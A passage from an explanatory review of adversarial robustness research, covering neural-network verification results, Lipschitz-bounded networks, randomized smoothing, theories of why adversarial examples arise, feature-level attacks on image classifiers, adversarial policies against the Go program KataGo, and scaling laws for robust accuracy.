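| Tiny ImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
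| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 125 | 0 | 75 |

The first row shows progress on the aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues studied in 2017, when checking a single property could take days and some runs never finished. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

A network's size alone doesn't determine how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 problems on VGG-16, which has 138 million weights, but left 75 of 200 unsolved on transformers with fewer than 80,000. Some of the VGG-16 problems let the attacker change only a single pixel, which probably leaves most ReLUs fixed as active or inactive. The transformers also contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU. Those 75 problems remained unsolved even though the transformers' designers had already cut them down to two or three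 layers and the attacker's budget was only 1/255 under L-infinity.

These percentages come from images selected to be hard to verify, not from ordinary test images. For CIFAR-100, the benchmark's designers removed images that a simpler method could certify. For the transformers, they also removed images on which an attack succeeded, which left cases close to the limit of the tools. The α,β-CROWN team proposed both benchmarks and several others, which may have favoured its own tool, although participants vote on which benchmarks count in the regular track. A problem that one tool fails on may be easy for another. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* studied earlier verifiers, including the 2022 competition, and found that the best tools complemented each other and none consistently beat the rest.

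Some tools in the competition also reported false proofs. One benchmark consists of 50 problems with hidden counterexamples, so any reported proof is almost certainly the result of a bug. NeuralSAT reported 12 proofs and CORA, another tool, reported 18, while α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples. On CIFAR-100, NNV reported proofs of 190 of the 200 properties, although α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29. NNV's false proofs may be due to a method its team had added that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

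NNV came first on CIFAR-100 under the official scoring. A counterexample counted only if it still violated the property when the organisers reran it on their own machines, where rounding could differ slightly. When Kaulen and colleagues allowed a tolerance of one millionth, 19 of NNV's claims were counted as errors and it dropped to last place on that benchmark. The same change raised α,β-CROWN's total to the full 1,600.

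Counterexamples are easy to check because anyone can run the network on them. But anyone who relies on a certificate that no counterexample exists has to trust the verifier's large body of code as well as a theorem, so some researchers are building verifiers that also produce a proof for a separate program to check. The competition's organisers want to require such proofs eventually.

The competition entrant SobolBox shows why proof matters. It samples inputs, refines the most promising ones and reports a property as true if it finds no violation, so it infers robustness from a failed attack. On the sentence benchmark, whose network has only 30 inputs, SobolBox reported 816 properties as true. α,β-CROWN proved 433 of the benchmark's 1,080 properties and had counterexamples to the other 647, so at least 383 of SobolBox's reports were wrong.

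### Networks built to change slowly

Branch and bound tries to prove something about a finished network. The alternative is to build the network so that the proof is easy. CLEVER divides the lead of the top class by an estimate of the steepest slope. A Lipschitz-bounded network is built with a known limit on that slope, the Lipschitz constant K, so dividing by K gives a proof instead of an estimate. Computing the certificate takes one run of the network.

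The usual way to get K is to multiply the layers' Lipschitz constants, which can greatly overestimate it. In the network with score 1.5 − relu(x) − relu(−x), the first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), which stretches distances by √2. The ReLUs don't stretch distances, and the final sum can stretch them by √2 again. The product is 2, so the certified radius at x = 0 is 1.5/2 = 0.75. But the score's slope is never steeper than 1, so the true radius is 1.5, twice the certified one. With ten layers whose constants are 2 each, the product would be 1,024.

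Designers therefore use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input and leave all distances unchanged. Each such layer has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, so the product of these constants is also 1. These matrices are hard to train because an ordinary gradient step makes them no longer orthogonal. LipNeXt, designed by Hu and colleagues, instead updates each matrix by multiplying it by a small rotation, which it approximates to save compute. It corrects the accumulated error after every pass through the training data.

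Hu and colleagues also had to replace convolutions, the layers that combine each pixel with its neighbours. They prove that a convolution on a single channel, with the image wrapped around at its edges, preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly changes its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its channels by one position and uses the orthogonal matrices for the mixing.

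These changes made it practical to train networks with up to two billion weights, where most earlier Lipschitz-bounded networks had fewer than a hundred million. On CIFAR-10, with extra synthetic training images, the largest version labels 92.7% of unaltered images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 81.7% at an L2 distance of 36/255. At 108/255, certified accuracy is 55.8%. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, the best certified accuracy is 41.2% at 36/255 and 22.4% at a distance of 1. The best earlier Lipschitz-bounded networks in the comparison reached 40.7% and 14.2%.

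### Guarantees from random noise

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, including one whose weights the evaluator can't see. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, runs the network on each copy and outputs the most common label. The certificate applies to this noisy voting procedure, not to the original network.

The vote can't change quickly because two nearby images have almost the same noisy copies. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the top label. If an attacker moves the image by an L2 distance r, that probability is still at least

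Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28. After a change of length 0.3, the top label still has a probability of at least Φ(1.28 − 0.6), or about 75%. The label is safe as long as the probability stays above one half, which gives a certified radius of

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p) = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64

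More noise increases σ but also hides the picture, which usually lowers p, so the designer has to find a compromise.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network, so the evaluator runs the network on a sample of noisy copies and uses a lower confidence bound in place of p. If all n copies get the same label, the lower bound at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/n), because a smaller p would produce that result less than one time in a thousand. Even with this complete agreement, a large certified radius requires thousands of runs. With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.75 for 100 copies, 1.23 for 1,000 and 1.60 for 10,000.

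The confidence level refers to the sampling used to estimate p, not to how often attacks fail. At 99.9% confidence, at most about one run of the procedure in a thousand overestimates p. Among 10,000 certified images, at most around ten certificates would therefore be based on an overestimate, and some of those images may be robust anyway. If p is not overestimated, the guarantee covers every change within the radius.

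Hu and colleagues object that even a 0.1% chance of error is too high for security-critical uses, and that a higher confidence level would need far more copies. Whether 0.1% is too high is a matter of judgement, but the claim about copies looks overstated. When all the copies agree, reducing the chance of error from one in a thousand to one in a million, with the same bound on p, only doubles the number of copies needed. Their objection to the amount of computation the method already needs is stronger. Because each image takes thousands of runs, most published evaluations use 1,000 test images or fewer, and a deployed system would need thousands of runs for every input.

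In return, smoothing certifies more images. At an L2 radius of 0.14 (about 36/255) on ImageNet, Zargarbashi and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 56.08% for a smoothed network with 2,000 runs per image. LipNeXt reaches 41.2% at that radius with one run per image and no sampling error.

### A cheaper guarantee on average

Zargarbashi and colleagues try to avoid most of the 2,000 runs by weakening the guarantee. Their proxy certificate replaces the slow check with a fast rule, such as approving a prediction if the network's confidence is above a threshold. They set the threshold using a sample of unlabelled images from the same source as the future inputs, and make it strict enough that the rule rarely accepts an input whose label an attacker has changed.

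The threshold has to allow for attacks that were not in the sample, and the smoothing formula can be used to calculate by how much. Suppose false approvals may make up at most 5% of inputs, with σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.14. In the simplest version of the method, the false approval rate on noisy but unattacked images has to be below Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − 0.28), or about 2.7%.

On ImageNet, this reduced the number of runs needed for the certificate from 1,950 to one. Choosing the label still took 50 runs, so total computation fell by a factor of about 39. The proxy approved 56.11% of inputs, while full smoothing certified 70.06%, and the measured rate of false approvals was 2.29%. Running the full check on every input the proxy rejected raised approvals to 72.35%, but total computation then fell only by a factor of 2.4.

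The 5% is an average over all future inputs. If the system approves 56% of them, almost 9% of its approvals could be false. The false approvals could also all fall in one category. If stop signs make up 2% of a car's inputs, every approval of a stop sign could be false without breaking the guarantee. Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge this, and the trade-off may well be sensible for filtering large numbers of ordinary inputs. But it is poorly suited to defending against an attacker who can choose which inputs to attack, and such attackers are the main reason for wanting a certificate.

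### Certified and attacked accuracy

LipNeXt's 81.7% on CIFAR-10 and the 73.71% at the top of RobustBench aren't directly comparable, because they measure robustness to different sets of changes. LipNeXt's limit is an L2 distance of 36/255, or 0.14, while the leaderboard's is an L-infinity distance of 8/255. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so shifting all of them by 8/255 makes a change with an L2 length of 1.74, about twelve times LipNeXt's limit. A change at LipNeXt's limit, spread evenly over the image, would move each value by about two thirds of one level out of 256. However, LipNeXt's limit allows some changes that the leaderboard's does not, such as moving a single value by 36 levels, so neither result implies the other.

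A comparison is fair only if both numbers use the same ε and the same distance. The leaderboard's network with a proven lower bound of 32.24% was evaluated at the same L-infinity budget of 8/255 as the top network. It is older, and newer certified training probably does somewhat better, but the 41-point difference gives an idea of how much lower robust accuracy is at that budget when it has to be proven.

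### Cost and overclaiming

Critics object that proven guarantees are not worth what they require and that calling them "proven" overstates what they establish. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a software-testing specialist who has worked at the AI company Anthropic, has raised both objections.

The evidence mostly supports the critics on accuracy and scale. The version of LipNeXt certified at a distance of 36/255 correctly labels 57.0% of unaltered ImageNet photographs, and the version certified at a distance of 1 correctly labels 41.0%. Ordinary classifiers exceed 80%. The verifiers at VNN-COMP struggled with transformers of 76,000 weights, while large language models have many billions.

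Researchers who work on certificates reply that the limits are receding. Verifying a property of the aircraft networks used to take days and now takes under two minutes. On a 400-class part of ImageNet, Hu and colleagues raised certified accuracy at a distance of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0% by making the network four times wider, with no sign of levelling off. Adding layers helped less, and going from 64 to 128 made no difference. This supports the claim that networks designed for certification improve with size. It is little help to someone who has to judge a network that another company trained for accuracy alone. The options there are branch and bound, which doesn't scale to networks of that size, and smoothing, which changes the classifier and multiplies the computation needed to run it.

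Another reply is that a proof doesn't have to cover the whole system. The safeNLP benchmark suggests putting a small verified classifier in front of a larger language system as a filter. The filter could detect, for example, questions about whether the user is talking to a robot and risky requests for medical advice. The verifier α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 of the benchmark's problems.

That benchmark also shows how people can read too much into a proof. The verified classifier receives 30 numbers that another network computes from a sentence. For each sentence, the designers generated variants with the same meaning, computed the numbers for each variant and drew the smallest box around them. The proof covers every point in the box. But an attacker writes words, and the numbers for a new paraphrase may fall outside the box. Calling the classifier "verified against paraphrases" would therefore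 be an overclaim, even though the theorems are correct. The same risk exists for images if someone shortens "no change within an L2 distance of 0.14 alters this label" to "provably robust". Whether small distances are the right thing to prove is a separate dispute.

Researchers working on guaranteed safe AI accept that a proof is only as good as its assumptions, and they try to make those assumptions explicit. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose three components: a world model that describes mathematically how a system's outputs affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows that the system meets the specification in that model. They allow guarantees of varying strength, from a proven limit on the probability of harm to an absolute proof.

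This is a fair answer to the charge of overclaiming, since anyone can see what the guarantee depends on and argue about it. But it also makes a guarantee harder to produce. A perturbation budget takes one line to write down, whereas a world model for a car or a chatbot would have to describe roads or people accurately enough for a proof about the model to hold in the real world. The VNN-COMP results are evidence only about the verifier, on small networks with simple properties, and don't show that anyone can write the other two components.

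### What a certificate does not explain

A certificate guarantees that a label will not change, but it doesn't identify what in the image or the network keeps the label stable. For the two-ReLU network, the proof is short enough to also explain the result, because the score falls as the size of x increases and x can't be large enough to change the label. A branch-and-bound proof with a million pieces is a million separate inequalities, and reading them doesn't show whether the network recognised a lorry by its wheels or by the road. Lipschitz and smoothing certificates are much shorter, but each reduces the network to a single number for the input, either the lead of the top class or the probability p, and two networks that rely on entirely different features can have the same number.

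A missing certificate is even less informative, because the proof method may have been too crude or the time may have run out. A smoothed classifier with p = 0.55 and σ = 0.5 gets a radius of only 0.06, and the nearest adversarial example may be much further away. The best tool in the competition found neither a proof nor a counterexample for 71 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems. For those 71 images, an engineer doesn't know whether to retrain the network or wait for a better verifier. For the 29 images with counterexamples, the engineer has an input that fails but still has to work out why.

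## The case for explaining failures

An engineer who has 29 counterexamples can add them to the training data, retrain the network and run the verifier again. If the new network gets all 29 right, the retraining may have removed the cause of the failures, or the network may now fail on other images that nobody checked, and the score is the same either way. People who want explanations think much of robustness research is like this, with scores rising while nobody can say what has changed inside the networks.

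Proponents of explaining failures value knowing the cause because it can guide a repair. An engineer who knows why the attack on the PDF detector worked wouldn't just make the detector ignore the keyword "/Linearized", because the attack would switch to the keyword with the next largest weight. An attack success rate wouldn't reveal this problem. If all the test files were padded with "/Linearized", the bad repair would even appear to work.

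All of this depends on having the right cause. For deep networks, researchers have proposed several.

### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to the near-linear behaviour of neural networks, which lets small changes to many pixels add up to a large change in the output. If a linear classifier gives 784 pixels weights of 0.05 or −0.05, moving every pixel by 0.1 in the harmful direction shifts its score by 784 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 3.92. If the directions are random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical shift is √784 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.14, 28 times smaller. This would explain why the networks that Szegedy and colleagues tested coped with heavy random noise but failed under much smaller changes computed to mislead them.

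The theory predicts that one step along the gradient will often change a label, as it did for Goodfellow and colleagues' digit network. It doesn't explain why a network is sensitive in some directions and not others, or why the pattern that made a model confuse 3s with 7s didn't look like anything recognizable.

### Patterns that people do not use

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue that those meaningless-looking patterns carry information about the class. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry an animal looks. With two classes written as y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y · f(x) over images x is positive, which means that the feature is correlated with the correct class. It is robust if this average stays positive after an attacker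 has made the worst allowed change to every image. Some useful features are not robust.

Suppose one feature averages +1 in the first class and −1 in the second, with a standard deviation of 1. An independent feature averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If both follow normal distributions, each alone identifies the class correctly 84% of the time. The best classifier uses both, gives the second feature ten times the weight of the first, and is right 92% of the time. If an attacker can shift each feature by 0.2, the first feature is barely affected, but the second one's average moves to the wrong side of zero and the classifier's accuracy falls to 44%. A classifier that used only the first feature would be right 84% of the time without the attack and 79% with it, but training for accuracy alone favours the more fragile classifier that uses both.

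Ilyas and colleagues tested whether image networks rely on such brittle features with a relabelling experiment:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a new class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that depends on the old class.
3. Alter the image within a small budget until the classifier outputs the new class.
4. Change the label to the new class. To a person, the training set now contains pictures of dogs labelled "cat".
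5. Train a new network from scratch on these images and labels, and test it on unaltered images with correct labels.

If the alterations were only quirks of the first classifier, the new network would learn nothing useful about real cats and should do no better than chance (10% on CIFAR-10). Its accuracy was far above that. The table gives accuracy on unaltered test images, including those from a reduced version of ImageNet.

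| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new classes chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new classes chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most convincing. Under the fixed rule, every dog might be labeled "cat", so a network that learned from visible shapes would call the test dogs cats and score close to zero. Faint traces of visible features could have helped a little when the labels were random, as Gabriel Goh pointed out in a response to the paper, but under the fixed rule they would point to the wrong class.

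The theory also predicts transfer, where an adversarial example made for one network fools another, because two networks trained on similar data should learn similar brittle features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-rule data from one classifier. The designs that learned most from this data were also the ones fooled most often, after ordinary training, by the classifier's adversarial examples.

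### Many features in few dimensions

A more recent theory concerns how networks store features. A layer with 20 units can keep 20 features completely separate by storing them in directions at right angles to each other. It can also store 100 features in directions that are only roughly at right angles, but then each feature slightly activates some of the others. This arrangement, called superposition, works because an ordinary input activates few features at once, so the interference stays small and the network can learn to ignore activations below some threshold.

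An attacker can make the interference large by slightly activating many features at once. Suppose fifty other features each add a tenth of their activation to the reading for "cat", and readings below 0.3 have no effect. An ordinary image that fully activates two of the fifty produces a false reading of 0.2, which is below the threshold. An attacker who raises all fifty by only 0.1 produces a reading of 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the "cat" feature activates although the image contains nothing like a cat.

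Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on 30 small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. They varied how often each feature was active, because networks pack in more features when the features are rarer. They then attacked the networks with L2 changes of up to 10% of the average input length. Networks with more features per dimension were more vulnerable, apart from a dip where the networks arranged features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training, in turn, reduced the packing.

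On ResNet18, a standard image network, Gorton and Lewis could test only this second direction. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that try to rebuild a layer's activations from a few features, and assumed that a layer with more superposition is harder to rebuild. Layers from more robust networks were easier to rebuild. PGD attacks also raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. Both results fit the theory, but the first is indirect evidence. Gorton and Lewis couldn't think of another explanation for it, but a network that represents fewer things might be easier to rebuild whether or not it represents them in superposition.

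Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, made a sharper prediction, about the direction of the attack. In their artificial task, each input is evidence for one class, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. A linear network has to solve it with fewer hidden dimensions than classes. If W is the matrix that maps inputs to the hidden layer and w is the direction in which the network reads off a class, the best small L2 attack is proportional to

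Wᵀ(w_target − w_source)

The attacker should therefore change each input according to how well its direction in the hidden layer aligns with the difference between the two class directions. PGD, which doesn't use this formula, found nearly the same changes. On a scale where 1 means identical directions, the match was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Attacks transferred 98% of the time between networks whose data forced the same arrangement of features, and 5% when the arrangements varied freely.

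The match is weaker in realistic image networks. Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer just before the output of CIFAR-10 transformers and compared the attack's effect on classes other than the source and target with the effect predicted from interference. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions, but that network labelled only 58.7% of unaltered images correctly. With ten dimensions, accuracy rose to 89.3% but the correlation fell to 0.16, so the prediction accounted for less than 3% of the variation. A common training penalty on large weights could raise the correlation to 0.79 without any narrow layer. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but not necessary for them. Their image tests looked mainly at the output layer, so they could understate how much interference in earlier layers matters.

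### Where the theories disagree

Much of the evidence fits more than one theory. Gorton and Lewis, for instance, suggest that networks learned something from the relabelled images because attacks activate combinations of useful circuits. That may be right, but they proposed it after the fact and didn't test it. The theories differ more clearly on what would make the failures go away.

Linearity may make attacks easy to find, but it can't be the whole cause of adversarial examples. When Stevinson and colleagues gave their artificial linear network as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attack attempts produced no adversarial examples. They counted an attack as successful only if the true answer, which they could recompute exactly, stayed the same.

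According to Ilyas and colleagues, removing the brittle features from the training data should make a normally trained network robust. To test this, they took each training image and altered an unrelated image until an adversarially trained network represented the two in the same way. The altered image was given the training image's label, and in principle only the features that the robust network used still predicted that label. Networks trained normally on these altered images did become more robust. But when Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255 was only 2.0%, against 61.6% for adversarial training. They found that brittle features remained in the altered images. The low accuracy therefore does not refute the theory, but nobody has yet removed the brittle features well enough to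 show that doing so makes a network robust.

Some adversarial examples don't seem to involve predictive features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran built examples that didn't transfer and from which a new network couldn't learn. Crawford and colleagues call these "bugs" and identify them by showing each altered image to four more networks of the same design, trained from different random starting points. If the image hardly affects those networks, the attack has exploited a peculiarity of one network. Bugs are also fragile. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, 86% of the attacks built not to transfer reverted to the original label, compared with 4.5% of ordinary PGD attacks.

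In ordinary networks, a sizeable share of successful attacks at small budgets exploited bugs, while larger attacks mostly manipulated predictive features. Sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that favours weights whose exact values matter little, protected mainly against bugs. This supports explaining failures, because robust accuracy would rise somewhat, but readers couldn't tell from that number alone that the gain came mainly from protection against bugs.

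Superposition implies a different repair, which is to give the network enough room to keep its features apart. This worked completely in the artificial task, where every input is real evidence for its class and so there are no brittle patterns. The result shows that adversarial examples can arise without such patterns, but not what more room would do for a network trained on photographs, which contain plenty of them. A decisive experiment would reduce superposition in a full-size image network while keeping the data fixed, but Gorton and Lewis know of no way to do that. For now, the relabelling experiment is the strongest evidence for any of these theories, because it used real images and random quirks couldn't explain its result, though several causes probably operate together.

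### Gradients that people can read

The theory of brittle features also explains a side effect of adversarial training. An ordinary image network's gradient, shown as a picture, looks like noise to a person, whereas the gradients of adversarially trained networks tend to follow recognisable parts of the object.

The example with two features shows why. The best classifier's gradient is its weights, 1 and 10, so it points almost entirely along the brittle feature, even though the classes differ ten times more in the other one. Ilyas and colleagues analysed a similar problem and showed that adversarial training acts much like adding the same amount of variance to every feature. If it adds 1 to both variances, the weights become 0.5 and about 0.1. The gradient then points mostly along the feature in which the classes differ most. In a photograph, that would be something a person can see.

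So the gradient becomes readable because the network has changed. Smoothing the gradient picture of an ordinary network to make it look sensible hides patterns that the network uses. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that an explanation can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network as long as networks rely on such patterns.

The effect may not carry over to other kinds of data. Their analysis covers two bell-shaped clouds of points and an attacker limited by L2 distance, and adversarial training aligns the gradient with whatever distance limits the attacker. This helps people interpret gradients for photographs, because people can't see changes that are small under L2 or L-infinity, and a network that ignores those changes has to rely on larger ones. Nobody has an equally good distance for sentences, where swapping a single word can reverse the meaning. A language network's gradient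 also points to places between words, which people can't look at as they can a picture.

### Objects that change the label

Another option is to change the attack instead of the network, so that a person can understand what the attack found. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) used an image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a picture. They adjusted numbers inside the generator until its picture, pasted over a sixteenth of a photograph, made a classifier output a chosen wrong label. Each patch had to work on many photographs of the same class. Because the generator had learned to make realistic images, many of the patches contained shapes and textures that people could describe.

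The patches that turned bees into flies contained coloured circles. This suggested that the network mistook a bee with colourful balls for a fly, but the cause could have been some other pattern in the patch that nobody had noticed. To find out, the researchers pasted in a traffic light, an everyday object that fitted the description. On one photograph, the network went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% confidence in "fly". The researchers call this a copy/paste attack. It is a good test because they had to use the description to predict a failure on a picture that the original search had not produced.

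It doesn't show how often such descriptions are right. The researchers tried up to ten natural patches for most of the attacks and printed the six most successful results out of 50 photographs. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) give proper rates in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*. Their program makes ten artificial patches for each pair of classes and searches about 265,000 natural images for those that the classifier represents most similarly to the patches. It leaves out images that the classifier would associate with the target class, tests the best 300 and keeps ten. It found working patches for all nine copy/paste attacks that earlier researchers had published for ImageNet classifiers.

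The program then ran on 5,000 pairs of classes that the classifier already tended to confuse. Of the 50,000 natural patches it kept, 3,451, or 6.9%, produced the target label on at least half of the photographs. As a control, the researchers pasted in pieces of real images of the target class, and 10.4% of those worked that often, so the unrelated objects were not much less effective. Patches worked much less often between dissimilar classes. When the researchers tried to make the classifier label clothing as traffic-related objects, to study how a car's vision system might miss a pedestrian, only one patch in 1,000 worked at least half the time.

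Some of the descriptions suggest a repair. The classifier labeled envelopes as cartons when cats were in the picture, and labeled a bicycle built for two as a tricycle when young children were present. Casper and colleagues trace both errors to biases in the training data, so an engineer could collect photographs that break the association and then test the classifier on new pictures of cats with envelopes. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) uses deliberately planted faults to examine whether tools of this kind find the true cause.

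### The ring in KataGo

The best-documented weakness that people can describe comes from Go, a board game in which players capture groups of stones by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines for each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

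Wang and colleagues trained an attacking program by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. When KataGo played without search, their first attacker won 99.9% of its games by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

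A second attacker, trained against the repaired program, exploits a weakness that is harder to fix. It beat the original KataGo in 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits, and in 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, a level of search that takes over an hour per move. Yet the attacker loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of connected stones, which the attacker then surrounds and captures. For most of the game KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

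A Go expert on the team studied the game records and learned to do this without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which should make losing practically impossible. He and other players used the ring against several other Go programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. The attacking program, trained only against KataGo, won just 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. A person can adapt during a game, so the comparison isn't exact, but the description seems to have carried over to other programs much better than the attacker did.

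KataGo's developer also knew about the ring. From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's training games started from ring positions, and by May 2023 a new version won all 50 games against the original attacker with only 32 visits per move. That result suggested the repair had worked, but when Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it began to win again with a slightly different ring.

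In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two defences of their own. For the first defence, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. For the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer. The table gives the win rates of attackers trained against each version. The amount of search differs from row to row, and more search usually makes KataGo harder to beat.

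| Version attacked | Weakness used | KataGo's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | Ring | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
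| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The newly trained attacker that won 81% of games against the nine-round version at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. But training that attacker took less than 5% of the computation used to train the version it beat. To a person, the rings look alike and are about equally easy to defend against. The defended networks seem to have learned to recognise particular rings without learning what the rings have in common.

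The transformer also tested a deeper explanation. KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, learns a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails on large rings. If so, a network without convolutions might avoid the mistake. Tseng and colleagues' transformer played at the level of top human players but still lost 78% of its games to a ring attack, so convolutions can't be the cause. They now suspect the training method, in which a program plays only against itself and may rarely encounter such positions. Wang and colleagues had earlier found a few channels in layer 26 of the network whose activity depended strongly on whether a ring was closed, and adversarial training changed the same channels. These findings narrow down where the mistake occurs, but nobody has yet worked out the faulty calculation.

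A person could use the description of the ring to win, and researchers could use it to recognise the old weakness in each defended version, but it wasn't enough to remove the weakness. The passing mistake disappeared because a programmer could write the correction as a rule. A beginner can understand the correction for rings just as easily, but KataGo's evaluation of which groups are safe is spread over millions of learned weights, so its developer could only add examples and hope the network would generalise from them.

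### An explanation without a rate

Those who prefer measurement object that none of these explanations comes with a failure rate. Learning that an image classifier labels envelopes as cartons when a cat is present is of little use to someone deciding whether to use it, unless they also know how often cats and envelopes appear together and how often the label then changes. A network that hardly ever fails in practice might still have a long list of such failures.

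Explaining a failure shows researchers where to measure. People had used KataGo since 2019 as a practice partner and to analyse games, apparently without anyone exploiting its weakness with ring-shaped groups of stones. An average over ordinary games would still not have revealed it. Once the weakness had been described, researchers could set up ring positions on purpose and measure how each new version handled them. Casper and colleagues likewise used descriptions to measure success rates, by pasting the described objects into photographs and counting the labels that changed.

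This is a good answer, although in both cases an attack exposed the weakness before people described it. A description can also narrow the search too much. The attacker that made KataGo give away two stones used no ring, and Tseng and colleagues found it by starting from an early version of the old attacker that had not fully learned the ring strategy. A test of only ring positions would have missed this weakness, which made KataGo lose 91% of its games at 512 visits.

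## Whether a robustness number measures the failures that matter

In any robustness test, the evaluator decides what the attacker may do and what counts as a failure. A score can be exact under those definitions and still leave out the failures that people worry about, as a test of KataGo only on ring positions would. On CIFAR-10, the best-studied test, the definition of failure turned out to be partly wrong.

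### A predicted ceiling near 90%

The network at the top of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard came from a project to find out why nobody has solved the problem on such simple pictures. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used adversarial training on networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, with between 5 million and 100 million artificial pictures of the CIFAR-10 classes. They then fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data. If the artificial pictures are as good as real ones, one of these formulas is

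L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fit to the results. A larger network shrinks the first term and more images shrink the second, with diminishing returns. If α were 0.5, halving the first term would take a network four times as large. Only better images shrink E, and even perfect ones leave some of it. Bartoldson and colleagues fit the formula to four sets of artificial images and could then accurately predict the loss of networks trained on two sets they had left out.

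The formulas imply that the network and the training set should grow at about the same rate, and that an earlier record holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for the computation used to train it. A network of 79 million weights, trained with the same amount of computation, raised robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.59%. With more computation, robust accuracy reached 73.71%.

But the formulas also imply that scaling up current methods won't solve the problem. Even with unlimited training pictures of perfect quality, robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, very roughly a billion times what the best network needed. Such a long extrapolation could be well off, although two formulas with different forms gave similar values for E, 0.48 and 0.52.

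### What people saw in the attacked images

A ceiling below 100% could mean that the formulas are wrong, or that no classifier could get every attacked image right. To find out which, three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 each labelled all 2,629 test images that the best network got wrong under AutoAttack. The three people labelled about 64% of them correctly on average. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

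Many of the images no longer matched their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the labellers gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had produced a clear picture of something else. The rest showed no clear object.

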